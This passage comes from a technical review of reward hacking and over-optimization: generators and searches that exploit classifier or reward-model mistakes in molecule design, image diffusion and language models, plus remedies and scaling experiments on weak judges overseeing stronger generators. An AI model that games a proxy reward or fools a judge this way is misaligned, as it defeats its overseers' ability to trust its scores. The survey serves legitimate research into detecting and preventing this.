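where π is a classifier's measure of whether the image still belongs to its class, and λ sets how much that counts. The study calls this a classifier-validity tilt. Suppose one image has a reward of 0.34 and a class probability of 0.14, and another has 0.30 and 0.80. At λ = 0 the first image wins. Once λ exceeds about 0.06 the second does, at a cost of 0.04 in reward. As λ increased in the experiments, the images kept their class better and the steering reward fell smoothly. The study presents this as a trade-off and not a fix. The classifier that supplies π also stops being a held-out judge, since the steering now searches for outputs that it scores highly.

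### Molecules and duplicate classifiers

Drug designers face the same problem when a program searches for molecules that a classifier predicts will act on a given protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, had no laboratory to test the results, so they checked them with near-copies of the classifier. They split the known molecules for each of three proteins, called EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, into two halves and trained three classifiers:

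- The optimization classifier learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. The score is the share of trees that vote "active". Three programs then searched for high-scoring molecules. One fine-tuned a network that writes molecules as strings of characters, another mutated and recombined molecules, and the third searched a compressed numerical representation of them.

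The optimization score kept rising, but both control scores ended up much lower, and in some runs they fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks of one classifier, based on the model control score, and quirks of one half of the data, based on the data control score. They proposed stopping the search once the control scores stop rising. However, the data set aside for the control can't be used to improve the classifier that steers the search.

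Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed before the search began. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added structural variants to get smoother estimates, and scored them with all three classifiers. Even on these ordinary molecules, the average difference between the optimization and data control scores reached about 0.3 at the highest optimization scores. For EGFR, the best molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimization classifier and below 0.2 with the data control. A search that raised the optimization score would therefore have produced a gap between the two scores even if it found nothing unusual.

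The disagreement is unsurprising given how few active molecules the classifiers had to learn from. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR set are active, so each classifier in the new experiment learned from about 18 active examples.

To test whether the initial disagreement explained the whole gap, Langevin and colleagues estimated the control scores to expect at every step of the search. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores at random from set-aside molecules with a similar optimization score. The actual control scores didn't fall below the range that contained 95% of these draws, so the initial disagreement was enough to explain the gap.

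The researchers then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For JAK2, they used more trees and required at least three examples at the end of every branch. For a new protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. They also started the searches from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from a large chemical database. This time the optimization and control scores stayed close together.

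The reply argues convincingly that a gap between judges after steering means little unless it is compared with the gap before steering. Its stronger claim, that exploitation of the optimization model does not explain the gap, goes beyond the evidence, and Langevin and colleagues say elsewhere that the searches may still exploit biases. Their 95% range describes individual molecules, but the curves they compare with it are averages, which vary much less. An average could therefore fall well below its expected value and still be inside the range.

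The new tasks also make the control a weaker check. Two classifiers trained on near-identical molecules will share many of their errors, which moves ρ towards 1 in the earlier calculation, so their agreement wouldn't reveal whether the search had found a flaw. The molecules give some reason for suspicion. On ALDH1, one program produced chains with sulphur-sulphur bonds and strings of repeated nitrogen-rich rings that no medicinal chemist would want, even though the control classifiers scored them highly. Langevin and colleagues regard this as a separate problem, but it still shows that agreement among the classifiers doesn't make a molecule useful.

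### Separating prior disagreement from a new failure

The dispute depends on how a held-out judge scores ordinary and steered outputs that the steering classifier rates equally, say at 0.8. If the judge gives both groups 0.5 on average, the steered outputs are no worse than their classifier score would normally imply. If it gives the ordinary outputs 0.5 and the steered ones 0.2, the search has found outputs whose low scores can't be explained by the initial disagreement between the classifier and the judge.

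With exact tilting or best-of-n, the second result can occur only by chance, because outputs with the same score keep the same relative odds. In the earlier worked example, every output that scored 0.99 was a fooling output before any steering, so the comparison at equal scores would show nothing new even after such outputs became dominant.

Initial disagreement therefore doesn't rule out exploitation, because selecting for a classifier's existing mistakes also counts. The comparison shows where the mistakes came from, which affects how to address them. If they were already present among ordinary molecules, the classifier needs better data. If they appear only in molecules the search constructs, as can happen with gradients or repeated mutation, limiting how far the search moves should also help.

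The comparison is hard to make at very high scores because few ordinary outputs reach them. On EGFR, the highest score among the set-aside molecules is about 0.6, so a generated molecule that scored 0.9 would have no match. A generator that can produce millions of unsteered samples eases this problem. Otherwise, the conclusion can cover only the range of scores that ordinary outputs reach.

Judges can also differ in strictness, and swapping their roles would reveal this. Classifier A steers the first run, B steers the second, and both score the outputs of each run. If B is merely stricter, it will give lower scores than A in both runs. If each run exploits the classifier that steered it, A will give the higher scores in the first run and B in the second. Eisenstein and colleagues do this on a large scale by using each reward model in turn to choose outputs for the others to judge.

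In the ICML image study, the failing and matched images had nearly the same steering reward, but their ImageReward scores differed by about one point. Prior disagreement between HPS v2 and ImageReward on normal images can't easily explain this gap, since the matched images scored well on both. The comparison would be cleaner if the matched images showed the same classes as the failing ones.

None of these designs can detect a mistake that every judge shares. For molecules, the remedy is to make the compound and test it. According to *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), molecules predicted to be active often turn out to be inactive when tested, mostly because the search over-optimized the predicted score. Synthesis is slow and expensive, so the study uses simulated assays instead. In a simulation, the true activity of every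 molecule is known by construction, including the strange ones that only a search would find, so researchers can measure the steering classifier's error directly. Their findings apply to real chemistry only to the extent that the simulated assay resembles a real one.

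## Tests of remedies

Turning the steering off ends exploitation, so a remedy is useful only if it leaves some control over the output. A fair test compares a remedy with ordinary steering at the same strength or the same proxy score, and uses a held-out judge to assess both. HedgeTune looks for the steering strength at which quality peaks, but it does not correct the classifier's mistakes. Other remedies try to correct those mistakes or to keep the search away from them.

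### Training the classifier on attacked images

Kawar and colleagues wanted guidance gradients that point towards features people can recognize. They took the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier for 128×128 ImageNet images and trained it from scratch on images that a program had altered to fool it. One training step has three parts:

1. The program takes a labelled photograph, say of a hen, and adds a random amount of diffusion noise.
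2. It works out which small change to the noisy image would raise the classifier's error fastest, and makes that change. It does this up to seven times, stopping as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong.
3. It trains the classifier to answer "hen" for the altered image.

The total change has a maximum length of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 49,152 values, that is about 0.002 each, on a scale that usually runs from −1 to 1. The early stop keeps the combination of heavy noise and a full attack from overwhelming an untrained classifier. At first the classifier gets most images wrong, so the program does not alter them, and the attacks become harder as the classifier improves.

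The attack raises the training loss more when the classifier's log probability has a steeper slope. For example, if the gradient of the log probability has length 4 and keeps its direction, a step of length 0.5 against it lowers the log probability by 2, which reduces a probability of 0.9 to 0.12. Such a step can easily erase a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels, but not the shape of a hen's comb. To keep its loss low, the classifier has to rely more on features like the comb.

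Some changes to the gradients still have little or no effect on the worst-case loss, contrary to Kawar and colleagues' argument that any change would now affect it. The function that Srinivas and Fleuret add to every logit still cancels. Fine ripples can survive too, because a ripple of height 0.001 in the log probability changes the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, however steep it is. The training does penalize slopes that persist over a distance of about 0.5, which are the ones that add up during sampling.

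The main test used the same generator throughout, with 250 steps and 50,000 images for each row.

| Guidance | s | FID | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The gain is modest. Ordinary guidance lowers FID by 2.94, and adversarial training lowers it by a further 0.12. The table shows each classifier at its best guidance strength, so it combines the effect of the training with that of doubling s. With both at s = 1, the ordinary classifier gave a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53, and the adversarially trained one gave 0.82 and 0.56. Adversarial training therefore doesn't reduce variety at equal strength, and the lower recall in the table comes from stronger guidance. On CIFAR-10, guidance had little effect with either classifier.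 The best FID was 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the adversarially trained one, compared with 7.67 without guidance.

Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made with the same class and random seed, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched its label. Among those who chose a side, the majority favoured the adversarially trained classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The gap was smaller across the 5,018 individual answers, because counting by pair gives a narrow majority the same weight as a unanimous one. Of those answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest were "same". The survey also compared images made at different guidance scales, s = 1 and s = 0.5, so some people may have preferred the clearer examples of a class that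 stronger guidance produces.

Human judges, who played no part in the steering, found the images somewhat better, but their judgments can't show why. Nobody steered with each classifier until the ordinary one gave high scores to bad images, then checked whether the new one took longer to fool. The main extra computation is in training, where each step needs up to seven additional gradient computations. Generation takes no more computation than before because the architecture is the same. An existing adversarially trained classifier wouldn't work because it wasn't trained on diffusion noise.

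*DiffAug* (2023) gives the guidance classifier a denoised version of the image alongside the noisy one, to get clearer gradients without attacks. On CIFAR-10, blanking the noisy version reduced average accuracy to 50.1%, while blanking the denoised version reduced it to chance. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on the denoised version, where shapes are visible.

### Steadying an existing classifier's gradient

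Random augmentation gets a more usable gradient from a classifier without retraining it, by averaging over altered copies of one picture. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, average over time instead. Their first test classifier was trained to recognize the attribute "female" in clean 64×64 photographs of faces. When they added diffusion noise in 400 steps, its accuracy fell to chance before step 100.

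Scoring the generator's guess at the finished picture, as Shen and colleagues do, restored much of the accuracy. But the gradient still changed more between neighbouring steps than that of a classifier trained on noise. Vaeth and colleagues therefore steer with a running average v of the gradients g:

v_t = 0.99 · v_(t−1) + 0.01 · g_t

In this average, a gradient component that reverses at every step shrinks to about 0.5% of its size, while a constant one eventually reaches full strength. The average starts at zero, which keeps the steering weak early on, when the image is almost pure noise and the gradient is least reliable. A constant gradient reaches 63% of its full strength after 100 steps.

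Without these measures, guidance from the clean-trained classifier altered the images so much that the generator produced nothing usable. With them, the same classifier gave an FID of 13.9 against real photographs of women, better than the noise-trained classifier. On a synthetic collection of sports balls, with baseballs as the target, the FID fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5 with the clean-trained classifier and these measures.

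Vaeth and colleagues used the classifier that had done the steering, rather than a held-out judge, to check whether the images showed the right class. It labelled more than 99% of the results on 256×256 portraits female, but they describe the male faces as only slightly changed, towards features the classifier associates with the female class, so people might not agree with those labels. FID is a separate check, but on faces it responds strongly to things outside the face. A running average also can't remove an error that always points the same way, and such an error would steadily move the image towards a fooling output.

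The method needs much more memory because it computes gradients through the generator as well as the classifier at every step. It also needs tuning, since the guidance strengths for the three image collections were 10, 15 and 150.

*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes another weakness of existing classifiers, which can become almost certain of the class long before the image is finished. In the most confident quarter of samples, confidence stayed near 100% for most of the sampling process. The gradient is then almost zero, so the guidance fades just when the image is taking shape. The proposed corrections need no retraining. They address steering that is too weak, but the finding is also relevant to exploitation, because a score that is near its maximum from the start can't show whether the finished image has the desired quality.

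### Keeping images close to the generator's own

Dathathri and colleagues didn't compare PPLM with and without its KL penalty. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this kind of comparison for images in *MIRA*.

Zhai and colleagues start with a method called direct noise optimization (DNO). It generates a picture, computes how changing the sampler's random noise would affect the reward, shifts the noise to raise it, and repeats the process, 50 times in these experiments. When they asked for a fly and used a reward for beauty, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it.

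DNO already keeps the noise from becoming too unusual, but Zhai and colleagues use a small example to show why this safeguard may not be enough. In the example, each denoising step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise with variance 1. If two starting values differ by d, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions approaches (θ² − 1) · d²/2 over many steps. With θ = 10, a starting difference of only 0.1 gives a final divergence of about 0.5. A real sampler isn't linear, but it can also magnify small differences.

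MIRA therefore penalizes changes in the images. Ideally it would maximize

reward − β · KL(images from the new noise ‖ images from the original noise)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence for real images, so Zhai and colleagues use a stand-in. They first replace the final images with whole denoising paths, which can only increase the divergence. Each path is a chain of normal distributions, and they approximate the difference between two such chains by

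Σ σ_t² · (‖s(x_t|z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t|z)‖²)

Here z₀ is the original noise, z is the new noise, σ_t² is the variance at step t, and s is the score, the generator's estimate of the gradient of log p(x). The formula is practical because the generator already computes s, but it is only a rough substitute for the KL divergence. It compares only the lengths of the score vectors, so two paths to unrelated pictures count as identical if their totals match. It can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their results to limited sampling, and leave open how closely the formula follows the real divergence.

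Drift was measured in two ways on 45 animal prompts. On the stand-in measure, DNO drifted further with every round while MIRA stayed near zero, as expected because MIRA minimizes that measure directly. CMMD, a measure of the distance between two collections of images, is better evidence because neither method optimizes it. Compared with 900 unsteered images, DNO's images had a CMMD of 0.281 and MIRA's had 0.063.

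MIRA stays close partly because it gains little reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's image to the unsteered one.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Minutes per image | Preferred to unsteered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.37 | 0.04 | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 1.64 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 5 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 5 | 60% |

DNO clearly exploits the proxy score. It raised the score by 3.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred its images to unsteered ones for only 19 of the 45 prompts. MIRA avoids this but raises the score less than a tenth as much, and it takes over a hundred times as long as generating an image without steering. Best-of-50 gained more reward than MIRA in a third of the time. When Zhai and colleagues limited MIRA to the time best-of-50 needs, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image for 24 of the 45 prompts, which is no better than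 chance.

GPT-4o took no part in the steering, but its instructions to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and oversaturation favoured MIRA, because these are typical faults of DNO's images. The human comparison is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues recruited 100 anonymous volunteers, randomized the order of the images and asked which they would rather receive for the prompt. An answer of "neither" or "both" counted as half a win. MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the larger SDXL, with HPS v2 as the reward, it won 55.75%, and on a faster version of SDXL it won 63.35% against another noise-optimization method.

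These volunteers confirmed that MIRA's images are better than those of a method that over-optimizes. They didn't compare MIRA with unsteered images, with best-of-n, or with DNO stopped after a few rounds. The last control matters most, because if DNO's images are just as good as MIRA's when its score has reached only 5.65, then stopping early works as well as MIRA without the penalty.

The penalty looks more useful for crude rewards. With a reward for darkness and a prompt for a white cat, DNO produced an almost black image with no cat, while MIRA darkened the image and kept the cat. MIRA still gained most of the available reward, with a darkness score of 0.89, compared with 1.04 for DNO and 0.09 without steering. How much the penalty weakens control therefore depends heavily on the reward.

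### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. A reward model may have narrow peaks, where a tiny change to an image raises the score a lot without making the image look better. Kim and Sim train the generator on the reward instead of steering a frozen one, so their results apply only indirectly to guidance, but they correct the same gradient that steering would follow.

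They replace the reward r(x) with the lowest reward within a distance ρ of the image, and approximate it with a single step downhill:

r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

Suppose one image scores 30 but its close neighbours score 24, while another scores 28 and its neighbours 27. Ordinary training favours the first image, and the flattened reward favours the second. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, so that training favours weights that can change slightly without sharply lowering the reward. The remedy leaves the reward model unchanged.

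While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2, they tracked how far the reward fell after one such step. Larger falls tended to coincide with lower scores from two reward models not used in training, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

The clearest controlled comparison uses AlignProp, an existing training method, on the prompts of the HPS v2 benchmark.

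| Generator | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised HPS and lowered PickScore, a mild sign of exploitation. With the flattened reward, both held-out models gave higher scores, but HPS rose about six times as much as it had with ordinary training. A remedy that only restrained the search would be unlikely to raise HPS that much, so some of the improvement may come from more effective training. For the two strongest training methods, whose scores had all improved together on these prompts, flattening raised PickScore by at most 0.17.

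Seventeen people also compared images from larger generators. They preferred the flattened version in about 57% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the generator, the training method and whether they were judging looks or the match with the prompt. Kim and Sim say this group is too small for firm conclusions. The flattened reward requires extra gradient computations in every training step and a search for suitable sizes of the two perturbations.

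### Using several classifiers

If classifiers make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Five 44-million-parameter reward models were used to choose among answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth. The five started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, but in a different order and with different starting weights in the final layer.

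Coste and colleagues combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose an answer fools one model and scores 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while a decent answer scores 1.5 with all five. The fooling answer has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, but the decent answer has the higher lowest score, 1.5 to 1. The decent answer also wins under the variance penalty, 1.5 to 0.52, with a multiplier of 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

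The search covered up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. With clean labels, all three combinations avoided the decline in true quality and finished about 30% above the average single model. With 25% of the labels wrong, the best combinations' gain over a single model rose to about 75%. True quality eventually declined under the mean, but not under the lowest score or the variance penalty. A variance penalty or lowest score also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the generator.

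The judge in this experiment had also supplied the training labels, so its scores measure agreement with the source of the labels, not with people. Eisenstein and colleagues used a more independent judge, a PaLM 2 model that had never seen the preference data. Their ensembles had five members of up to 3 billion parameters each, started either from one pretrained model or from five separate ones. The table shows how often a larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, rated the chosen summary above an unsteered one.

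| Chooser, best-of-n | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from one pretrained copy | 87.3% |
| Five from separate copies | 90.0% |

Tests with PaLM 2 confirmed that ensembles beat single models on both summaries and dialogue. The advantage of separate copies held up for summaries, but the kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly for dialogue. Taking the mean score worked about as well as any other way of combining scores, and taking the lowest was generally worse. That seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues searched at most 64 candidates and added no label noise. A badly mistaken ensemble member is far more likely to overrate at least one candidate among the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues searched.

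Ensembles can't catch a mistake that all their members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a generator on reward scores, about half of its answers became lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. A reward for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, leaving less to get wrong. The ensemble gave all of these changes high scores, as its members did. Training changed the generator much more than best-of-n does, so steering at moderate strength may have a smaller effect.

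Scoring with five models takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one, and pretraining each model separately takes far more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by putting three output layers on one shared network. A larger reward model rated generators trained with this network about as highly as those trained with three full models. But the three output layers are likely to make some of the same mistakes because they share a network.

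All these ensembles scored finished answers, and none supplied a gradient for steering. Averaging five gradients with independent errors would cut the squared error to a fifth. Taking the lowest score would be riskier, because its gradient comes from one member at a time and includes all of that member's error.

### Retraining on the outputs that fooled the classifier

Steering is an efficient way to find a classifier's mistakes. In the worked example from the theory, one unsteered output in a thousand fools the classifier, but at steering strength s = 30 about 86 in a hundred do. Labelling 100 steered outputs would therefore yield more fooling examples than labelling 50,000 ordinary ones. Retraining on them would remove some of the mistakes. But even a large cut in fooling outputs only modestly raises the steering strength at which they dominate, so someone would have to repeat the labelling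 and retraining to address the remaining mistakes.

*Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) builds this loop around a frozen generator. A classifier learns to tell human summaries from machine-written ones. As *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) explains, the classifier then re-ranks the candidates at every step of the search for the next words, favouring those that look human. The resulting summaries are added to the training data as machine-written examples, and the cycle can start again. Nobody has to label these examples, because anything the generator wrote is machine-written by definition. For sentiment or helpfulness, somebody would have to judge the steered outputs, which is the main drawback of this remedy.

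More recent tests train the generator. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), reinforcement learning searches for outputs that fool a strong reward model, and the reward model then trains on them. Generators trained on the retrained reward model were less prone to reward hacking and performed better. An older proposal, which the paper describes as too expensive, was to find such outputs by looking for disagreement with human annotators.

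*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models hardened by a combination of adversarial methods, with an ordinary reward model as the control. Generators trained against the hardened versions tended to stay closer to their starting point, especially when the hardening was stronger. A held-out judge, which was a separate language model, also preferred their answers. Going from medium to high hardening reduced the drift further but made no significant difference to the judge's preferences.

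## Experiments on weaker judges and stronger models

The remedies above try to make a given judge harder to fool, but the judges may have failed because the generators they steered were so much larger. If so, exploitation should get worse whenever the generator improves and the judge doesn't. An experiment can test this by changing the size of one model and keeping the other fixed. If only the gap in size mattered, making the generator ten times larger would do as much harm as making the judge ten times smaller.

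### A gold judge and its smaller proxies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. The gold model compared pairs of the generator's answers, and the team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized the generator's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

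For best-of-n, with d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the gain in gold score followed

R = d · (α − β · d)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d², the gain is gone once the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at 2 nats (about 19 samples), the gain would vanish at 8 nats (about 8,100 samples). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they checked it on a run with up to 60,000.

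The experiments on judge size kept the generator at 1.2 billion parameters. Larger judges led to better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the judge's number of parameters. There was weak evidence that size mattered mainly because it made the judge more accurate. Judges with the same error on held-out comparisons performed about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether their accuracy came from more parameters or more data.

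The generator's size had much less effect. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the team compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times the size of the judge. As expected, the larger generator gained less from steering, since its unsteered answers were already better. But both generators' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

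This is evidence against the idea that the gap in strength itself drives exploitation, though it comes from only two generator sizes. The experiments also can't detect the gold model's own mistakes, and Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people really want as the main thing their set-up leaves out. They tested best-of-n and reinforcement learning but not GeDi-style steering.

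### Later tests of the gap

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

According to the formula, steering further than the judge's data can support brings no benefit, and more data raises that limit slowly. Under the bounds, a hundred times as many comparisons justify between 2.3 and 4.6 extra nats of divergence.

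They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the best gold score over searches of up to 8,192 samples. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The theory explains a plateau better than a decline. Its proof assumes a proxy that makes the best possible estimate from the data, in which case extra steering is wasted but does no harm. The decline in Gao's curve requires a judge with worse errors than this proxy's.

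The generator stayed the same throughout, so these results show only the effect of changing the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied both the judge and the generator. Wang used reinforcement learning to train generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge, a language model that saw the solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured each judge's fooled fraction, which is the increase during training in the share of wrong answers it accepts, divided by the largest increase possible. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later, the increase is 31 points out of a possible 84, so the fooled fraction is 0.37. The table also gives each judge's initial AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

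| Judge | AUC, 0.5B generator | Fooled fraction | AUC, 1.5B generator | Fooled fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Changing the judge had a large effect, while changing the generator had a small effect with no consistent direction. One comparison that Wang had specified in advance helps distinguish between the two explanations. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge is 6.3 times as large as the small generator, while the 7-billion-parameter judge is only 4.9 times as large as the big one. If being larger relative to the generator protected the judge, the smaller judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but the generator fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

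Wang cautions that 12 combinations of judge and generator are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the generator. The exception paired a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and showed no sign of a gap effect, but that judge could solve about as many of the problems as the generator and came from a different model family. The experiment did not test a judge far weaker than its generator, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

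Parameter count was also a poor predictor of a judge's strength. Among judges from three families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

### When the generator's size did matter

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that generator size had an effect with one kind of judge but not with another. Generators of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote pairs of stories, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better story in each pair, and training made the generators more likely to write stories like the winner. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results.

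When the judge gave only a verdict, larger generators reached higher gold ratings. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter generator reached the highest peak, at around step 130, and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. One would expect this if a stronger generator found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say the curves don't establish the cause.

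The reasoning judges were more accurate on ordinary pairs of human-written stories, yet they were worse at training generators in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better generator than a later one with 82.3%. So accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't determine which judge is stronger under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that equal error means equal robustness, but given these results, that finding seems specific to their set-up.

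The gold ratings also call for some caution. In one of the runs with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may have had the same biases. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from verdict-only training in 42 of them, about what chance would produce.

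Several other recent results suggest that making the generator stronger has little effect or even helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak verifier, a model that checks answers against a list of criteria. The larger generators scored higher with a panel of reference judges, and the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three. *SpecBench* (2026) shows coding models some tests and hides others. Strong and weak models nearly all passed the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, although even the strongest model's score dropped somewhat.

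*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In these methods one network in effect serves as both generator and judge, and a larger one improves both, so the results don't isolate the effect of a stronger generator. By contrast, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, getting higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than less capable agents.

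These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on what kind of mistake the model can make. An agent may need skill to carry out a complicated exploit that a bad reward permits. Coding models may instead need skill to do the intended job, so the weaker ones fall back on code that only passes the visible tests.

### Small models that improve large ones

If a weak judge inevitably led a strong generator astray, steering with one would be pointless. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, show that it can help. Their guide is a pair of small language models, one tuned on human preferences and the other its version before that tuning. For a reply y to a prompt x, the score is

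log p_tuned(y|x) − log p_untuned(y|x)

If tuning made the small model three times as likely to write a passage, the passage scores log 3, or about 1.1. DExperts uses a similar contrast. Here the pair doesn't change the large model's word probabilities, though. It only chooses among passages that the large model has written:

1. The large model writes several continuations of the text so far, typically 30 tokens long.
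2. The small pair scores each text, and the program keeps the best few.
3. The large model continues from those, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose each model's replies over its own on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. The guide was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model whose replies won only 13.2% of the time.

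| Large model | Unsteered | Token reweighting | Best-of-n | Weak-to-strong search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 22.9% | – | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 34.4% | – | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | – | 19.6% | 20.1% |

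With Tulu 2, an even weaker guide whose own win rate was 9.5%, the largest Llama model's win rate rose to 39.1%. The individual gains are modest, but all ten combinations of guide and generator improved. Two reward models, with 13 and 34 billion parameters, also gave higher scores in all ten cases. None of these judges was a person, so the results show only that several models besides the guide rated the replies higher.

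A stronger generator can benefit because the guide only has to rank candidates correctly more often than not, rather than write good replies. The candidates already reflect the large model's knowledge. As with GeDi's two modes, comparing the two versions also cancels what they share, such as poor handling of technical terms.

How the program applied the signal also mattered. Token reweighting with the Zephyr pair slightly lowered the win rates of both Llama 2 models, while selecting whole passages raised them. Token reweighting did best in a second experiment, which aimed to produce positive film reviews. Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping "hate" for "love" is enough for that task. Selecting passages worked better for summaries of Reddit posts. A pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each improved summaries by Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters almost as much as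 fine-tuning the large models directly.

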